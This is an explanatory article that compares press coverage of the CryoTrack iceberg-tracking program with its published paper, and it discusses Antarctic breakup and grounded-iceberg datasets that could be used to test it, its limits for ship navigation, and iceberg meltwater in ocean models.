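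Breakup is one of the largest known sources of error in where models place iceberg meltwater. Models that omit breakup or large icebergs misplace hundreds of billions of tonnes of meltwater a year, which is about as much as estimates of calving differ. Grounding adds to the uncertainty. Olivé Abelló found in 2025 that it increases the release of fresh water on the continental shelf, and the 2026 map of stationary icebergs suggests that grounding is common.

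Marsh and colleagues found that icebergs usually supply about a tenth as much fresh water as sea ice and precipitation in the polar Southern Ocean, so putting some of their meltwater in the wrong place in a model often makes little difference. Icebergs matter much more near the coast, and in the south-west Atlantic sector their meltwater reaches about half of net precipitation. That sector is also one of the places where England and colleagues found meltwater concentrated once they included iceberg breakup.

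The effect on climate is less certain. In the simulations by England and colleagues, the meltwater did not alter the ocean. The Princeton team mapped where the water went but did not report how the currents responded. Measuring that response would take two long runs of a coupled climate model, one with breakup and one without, with the same large icebergs and calving in both.

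## The February 2026 announcement and the months since

The British Antarctic Survey announced CryoTrack on 5 February 2026, seven months after it became public, and news agencies reported the announcement the same day. Evans and colleagues had submitted their paper to *The Cryosphere* on 17 June 2025. The journal posted it for open discussion on 7 July, accepted the revised version on 22 August and published it on 21 January 2026. In places the announcement went further than the paper, and some reporters went further still.

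### What the survey claimed and what reporters added

AFP quoted the phrase "major blind spot" and several remarks by Ben Evans from the survey's statement. Oman News Agency's *AI Deployed to Monitor Iceberg Drift and Bolster Maritime Safety* (2026) also cites the statement for the claims that the tool identifies and names each iceberg and follows it from beginning to end. Other claims appear only in some articles, so they are probably the reporters' own wording.

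| Claim | Who made it | What the paper supports |
|---|---|---|
| It is a "world-first" | Survey | The first automatic tracker to keep family links through breakups |
| It identifies and names icebergs | Survey | It recognises and numbers outlines that it receives from elsewhere |
| It follows icebergs from birth | Survey | It starts with an iceberg's first outline and cannot link that to a glacier |
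| It shows where "each fragment" came from | Evans | It finds about a third of the parent-child links |
| It could fill a "major blind spot" | Survey | This is possible, but the paper does not test it |
| It was "trained" on Greenland icebergs | A reporter | The team tuned and tested it on hand-drawn outlines |
| Its data are already in an ocean model | A reporter | The paper describes no such use |

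"World-first" is a fair description of family trees built by a program, and Evans and colleagues similarly call theirs the first such method that they know of. The label doesn't fit automatic tracking, which dates back to at least 2005, or iceberg family trees in general, since the Canadian analysts drew theirs by hand. AFP also reported that the tool creates family trees "never before possible at this scale". The published test used only part of the Canadian database, so CryoTrack's published trees cover fewer icebergs than the hand-drawn ones. A program could process far more icebergs than analysts can, but this has not happened yet.

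"Identify" can mean finding an iceberg in an image or recognising one seen before. CryoTrack recognises icebergs, whose "names" are numbers, but does not find them. Some reporters took the word in the first sense. *New AI tool creates iceberg “family tree” from fragmented ice puzzle pieces* says the tool uses satellite imagery to locate icebergs, and Kubny (2026) gives a similar account in *AI Tracks the Life Cycle of Icebergs*. Their description would fit CryoTrack combined with a detector, such as the one the survey published in 2023, but the team has not published any scores for that combination.

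CryoTrack can't follow an iceberg from birth because it has no outline of the glacier or ice shelf. It might trace a fragment back to A-68A, for example, but a person would have to add that A-68A came from the Larsen C ice shelf. The paper's abstract is easy to misread on this point, because it says that lineages go back to an iceberg's "calving origin" but also that a source counts only if it is a larger iceberg. AFP also mentioned journeys that last decades, but the test covered much shorter periods. No Petermann calving in the Canadian database has outlines covering more than about three years and four months.

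The weakest claim in the statement is Evans's remark that "for the first time, we can see where each fragment came from." Near Petermann Glacier, CryoTrack traced only about half of the icebergs to the correct root. A claim about most of the ice, by area, would have been accurate. In Kubny's article the quotation became "every single ice fragment", which is even further from the results. Evans also said the tool provides observations that scientists had been missing. CryoTrack can link observations, but in the published test analysts had already linked the same outlines by hand, so the test produced no new information about where icebergs go.

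The word "trained" comes from *New AI tool creates iceberg "family tree"*, but nobody trained CryoTrack on examples of correct links. The word may lead readers to assume that the program was tested on separate data, when its settings and scores come from the same icebergs. heise's *Climate Research* has a better description, "initial tests", but it also reports that icebergs can reassemble, when the program reassembles only their outlines.

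Reports disagree most about whether the tool's data are already used in NEMO, the ocean model in the UK Earth System Model. *New AI tool creates iceberg "family tree"* says the information "can be incorporated" into climate predictions, and heise says it can be used to improve models. Kubny says the data "are incorporated" into NEMO. The first two accounts are more likely to be right, because the paper presents better ocean models as a future benefit.

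Other parts of the coverage were accurate. AFP correctly reported that people still track icebergs largely by eye and follow only the largest ones in the Antarctic, and that the test used observations from Greenland. The "blind spot" is also real, since most ocean models leave out breakup. The survey said only that CryoTrack could fill this gap.

### From February to December 2026

By early December 2026, no Antarctic test of CryoTrack, follow-up paper or model run using its results had come to light. But according to his profile in British Antarctic Survey's *Improving how we measure Antarctic sea ice*, Evans works mainly on detecting and tracking icebergs in the Southern Ocean. A July 2026 copy of the survey's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Lab* page also describes the 2023 detector as "the first step towards tracking the complete lifecycle of Antarctic icebergs". The page doesn't list CryoTrack,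 but it covers only a selection of projects and news, so the omission is weak evidence of what the team is doing.

Ten months is also a short time for this kind of work. A full test needs iceberg outlines made at short intervals and a reliable record of which fragment came from which iceberg. Evans and colleagues know of no Antarctic dataset with both. The National Ice Center's announcements could provide a small first test, because they record the parents of named fragments, such as A-23I and B-22J. Someone would still have to outline those icebergs and their neighbours in the satellite images. The test would cover only large fragments, which should be easiest for CryoTrack.

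Two newer Antarctic datasets could each supply part of a broader test. One records breakups, and the other contains thousands of computer-generated outlines.

### Antarctic icebergs that break in winter

Zhenfu Guan and colleagues compiled the 407 breakups in *Fragmentation patterns of Antarctic icebergs in sea ice* from Sentinel-1 radar images taken between August and October 2019. The Indian Ocean sector had the most breakups.

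How often icebergs broke depended strongly on the ice around them. In sea ice attached to the coast, or in mélange, a dense mixture of sea ice and iceberg fragments, monthly breakups equalled about 0.5% of the number of icebergs. Among icebergs larger than 10 square kilometres that were moving and rotating in drifting pack ice, the figure was more than 15%, according to *Fragmentation patterns of Antarctic icebergs in sea ice*. If those rates were each iceberg's monthly chance of breaking, about 3% of the first group would break within six months, compared with 62% of the second. Guan and colleagues conclude that the main influences on breakup in winter are ocean currents, collisions and internal waves, which travel below the surface between layers of water of different density.

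Researchers could use the record to test whether CryoTrack's jigsaw method works on Antarctic ice. If every breakup left at least two visible pieces, the 407 events would contain at least 814 parent-child links, and researchers could measure what share of them CryoTrack finds (its recall). To measure how many false links it makes, they would also need outlines of unrelated icebergs nearby, which the program has to reject as possible parents or children.

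Three months is enough to test CryoTrack on single breakups but not on long family histories. A Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its orbit every 12 days, so it would pass over a given place on the same track about eight times in that period, although neighbouring tracks can add more views. The record also covers only the waters near the coast in winter, so it can't show how CryoTrack would handle an iceberg such as A-68A, which broke up in the open ocean in summer.

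### A map of 39,619 stationary icebergs

The second dataset comes from *Grounded icebergs around Antarctica*, which Kaihong Jiao and colleagues published in August 2026. It maps icebergs that stayed in one place and shows how much automatic detection had improved since the survey's 2023 detector. Jiao began the work as a master's project, according to the Australian Antarctic Program Partnership.

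The team used 274 Sentinel-1 images taken between late February and early April 2025. It chose that period because there was unusually little fast ice, which is sea ice that is attached to the coast and can hold floating icebergs in place. Fast ice covered less than 100,000 square kilometres, the lowest extent on record, compared with an average of about 221,000 for the same season from 2000 to 2018. With less fast ice, a stationary iceberg was more likely to be aground.

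To find the icebergs, the team trained a neural network called ResUNet. It has the same two-part design as the U-Net that outlined giant icebergs in 2023, but its first half is a much deeper network already trained to recognise features in ordinary photographs. It also has attention modules, which give more weight to the features and parts of the image that help distinguish icebergs from their surroundings. The team trained and checked the network on 702 small sections of radar images in which people had outlined the icebergs by hand.

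A second program then looked for icebergs that appeared in the same place at least 12 days apart. Their centres could move by no more than 10 pixels, which is 400 metres in most of the images. For each possible match, the program calculated a cost:

*C* = 0.05*d* + 0.30*o* + 0.60*e* + 0.05*s*

Here *d* is the distance between the two centres, *o* measures how poorly the outlines overlap, *e* is the difference in how elongated they are, and *s* is the difference in their overall shape. The program rescales these measures so that it can add them, then finds the set of matches with the lowest total, whereas CryoTrack fits one child at a time and never revises a fit. But the program can match each iceberg to only one other, so it cannot represent a breakup.

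This process produced 50,448 candidates. The team removed those in water more than 1,000 metres deep, where an iceberg could not be aground, and applied stricter rules to small objects surrounded by dense sea ice. These steps eliminated 10,829 candidates and left the 39,619 on the map.

Some of these icebergs may not be aground. The paper classes the 27,634 that had no contact with fast ice as high-confidence grounded icebergs. It gives their share as 67.4%, although the count works out at 69.7%. Fast ice may have been holding the rest, roughly three in ten on either figure.

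### How good the computer-made outlines are

The headline F1 score of 0.91 comes from one area of 50 by 50 kilometres off Adélie Land in East Antarctica. The team outlined the icebergs there by hand in 12 images from 2021 and compared the results pixel by pixel. It also checked eight images from 2025 in other places:

| Test | F1 score for pixels |
|---|---|
| Adélie Land, average of 12 images | 0.912 |
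| Adélie Land, icebergs of 1 km² or more | 0.939 |
| Adélie Land, icebergs under 1 km² | 0.861 |
| Adélie Land, December only | 0.847 |
| Lowest score among the 2025 images | 0.609 |

Surface melting probably lowered the December score by changing the radar echo. The two worst images from 2025, which both scored about 0.61, used only the horizontal radar channel, in which icebergs and rough sea ice can look alike. In those images, fewer than half of the pixels the network labelled as iceberg were actually iceberg. Many such errors would not reach the final map, because the test for staying in one place would exclude drifting sea ice. That test would not help a system designed to track moving icebergs.

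Jiao and colleagues compare their score of 0.861 for small icebergs with 0.678 for the 2023 detector. The comparison is probably unfair, because 0.678 looks like a score for whole icebergs, on which the 2023 detector did much worse than on pixels. The two teams also tested their detectors in different seas. The new network may still be better at finding small icebergs, but these scores do not show by how much.

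The smallest iceberg the new method can record is 0.016 square kilometres, or 10 pixels that are each 40 metres wide. A square iceberg of that size would be about 126 metres across. Ten pixels may be enough to detect an iceberg, but they are too few to recognise it by shape. CryoTrack would place its 256 points around an outline made of only a few pixel edges, so many of the bumps it measured would come from the pixel grid. Jiao and colleagues found shape measurements unreliable below 25 pixels, or 0.04 square kilometres, even though their method compares much coarser features than CryoTrack does.

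The tracking results illustrate the problems that automatic outlines could cause. An expert checked 241 tracks of stationary icebergs in the Adélie Land images, and the program had captured the full stationary period for 77% of them. It recognised others too late or lost them too early, because sea ice hid their edges or meltwater weakened the contrast. It sometimes merged crowded icebergs into one, and in summer it could split a single iceberg into several. CryoTrack would have to handle the same errors while the icebergs were also drifting, turning and breaking.

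### Using the map to test CryoTrack

The grounded icebergs could help test CryoTrack's first stage. CryoTrack recognises an iceberg mainly by its size and shape, but a grounded iceberg can also be identified by its position. Researchers could use a computer to outline the same grounded iceberg in successive images, then measure how much CryoTrack's five features changed. This would show how much of CryoTrack's success near Greenland depended on analysts copying and trimming the same outline.

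The map can't be used to test the second stage because it doesn't link parent icebergs to their children. It also has no icebergs of 100 square kilometres or more. The team concentrated on smaller ones, and its network tends to split the outline of an iceberg too large to fit in a single section of the image. A complete Antarctic system would therefore need another way to outline the largest icebergs, which are at the top of most family trees.

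Crowding would make tracking difficult in some places. Half of the stationary icebergs lie along just 4.9% of the coastline. In the densest areas, including the waters near Thwaites Glacier, there are up to 41 in a 5-by-5-kilometre square. In Petermann Fjord, crowding and fresh calving together have already led CryoTrack to match icebergs to false parents. The survey's original study area, the Amundsen Sea, includes the front of Thwaites, so a test there would probably be at least as hard as in Petermann Fjord.

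Tracking could also help to show how the loss of small grounded icebergs affects fast ice. Jiao and colleagues suggest that clusters of these icebergs hold fast ice in place like a picket fence, and that the fast ice in turn shelters the ice shelves from ocean waves. Small icebergs may melt and float free more readily as the sea warms, which could destabilise the fast ice. The map covers only one season, so it does not show whether fast ice broke away after the icebergs left. Repeated maps, with each iceberg tracked from one to the next, could show when the small icebergs disappeared and whether larger icebergs upstream had supplied new ones.

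### What ship navigation would need

The survey's announcement prompted several reports that CryoTrack could help ships. AFP wrote that the technology could be adapted for this purpose, which is a fair description because the published system is not a navigation tool. The International Ice Patrol and the Canadian Ice Service already provide information about dangerous ice in northern waters. According to The Arctic Institute, direct observations are scarce in the open Southern Ocean, and monitoring there depends on satellites.

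A ship's crew first needs to know where the icebergs are now, but an iceberg can drift tens of kilometres between two Sentinel-1 passes on the same track. More frequent images would help, but a detector would still have to process each one, and the results would have to reach ships while still current. In 2023 Evans said, according to Refractor, that the survey's detector could easily be scaled up and work in near real time. According to the CryoTrack paper, however, most detection methods are not yet scalable enough for operational monitoring.

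CryoTrack is also least reliable for small icebergs. Many icebergs that can damage a ship are smaller than the pieces in the Canadian database, and even the new Antarctic map leaves out dangerous ice below its 126-metre limit. Ships would still need radar and lookouts to find nearby ice that satellites had missed.

A live version of the program would also have to build its drift map using only the movements recorded so far. In the published test, Evans and colleagues built the map from tracklets across the whole record from 2008 to 2013. A live version would have to treat missing icebergs differently too. CryoTrack drops a lost iceberg after six time steps, which is reasonable when reconstructing a family tree. But an iceberg that satellites have not detected for two weeks is still a hazard to ships, so a chart should keep expanding the area where it might be until someone finds it or it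 has had time to melt.

CryoTrack records where an iceberg has been but does not predict where it will go. Forecasting its drift is the next step, and requires expected winds and currents, the iceberg's size and preferably its depth below the water. If a small iceberg picks up 2% of the wind's speed, a wind of 15 metres per second adds about 26 kilometres a day to its drift.

Some of the forecasting tools already exist. The University of Southampton's *Iceberg forecasting* describes two iceberg models built around the ocean model NEMO. In one, icebergs drift and melt within the full three-dimensional ocean, as climate simulations require. The other, SAS-ICB, calculates how icebergs respond to sea-surface conditions that NEMO has already simulated. The UK Met Office has used NEMO for daily ocean forecasts and climate prediction. CryoTrack could supply an iceberg's recent path, which forecasters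 could compare with the model's prediction to correct its errors.

For this purpose, CryoTrack's first stage matters more than its family trees, because a captain has to avoid an iceberg regardless of which one it broke from. The family links might still help indirectly. A parent's thickness gives a first estimate of how deep its fragments reach, which matters to operators of seabed pipelines and cables. A detected breakup would also warn ships that smaller pieces were probably nearby.

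The survey has developed a separate AI tool that plans efficient routes for ships in polar waters, but the paper does not connect CryoTrack to it. According to Evans's profile on the website of the Cambridge NERC DTP, a doctoral training programme, much of his work supports navigational safety. The main remaining challenges listed there include frequent detection across different satellites and tracking that can support forecasts of drift, melting and breakup.
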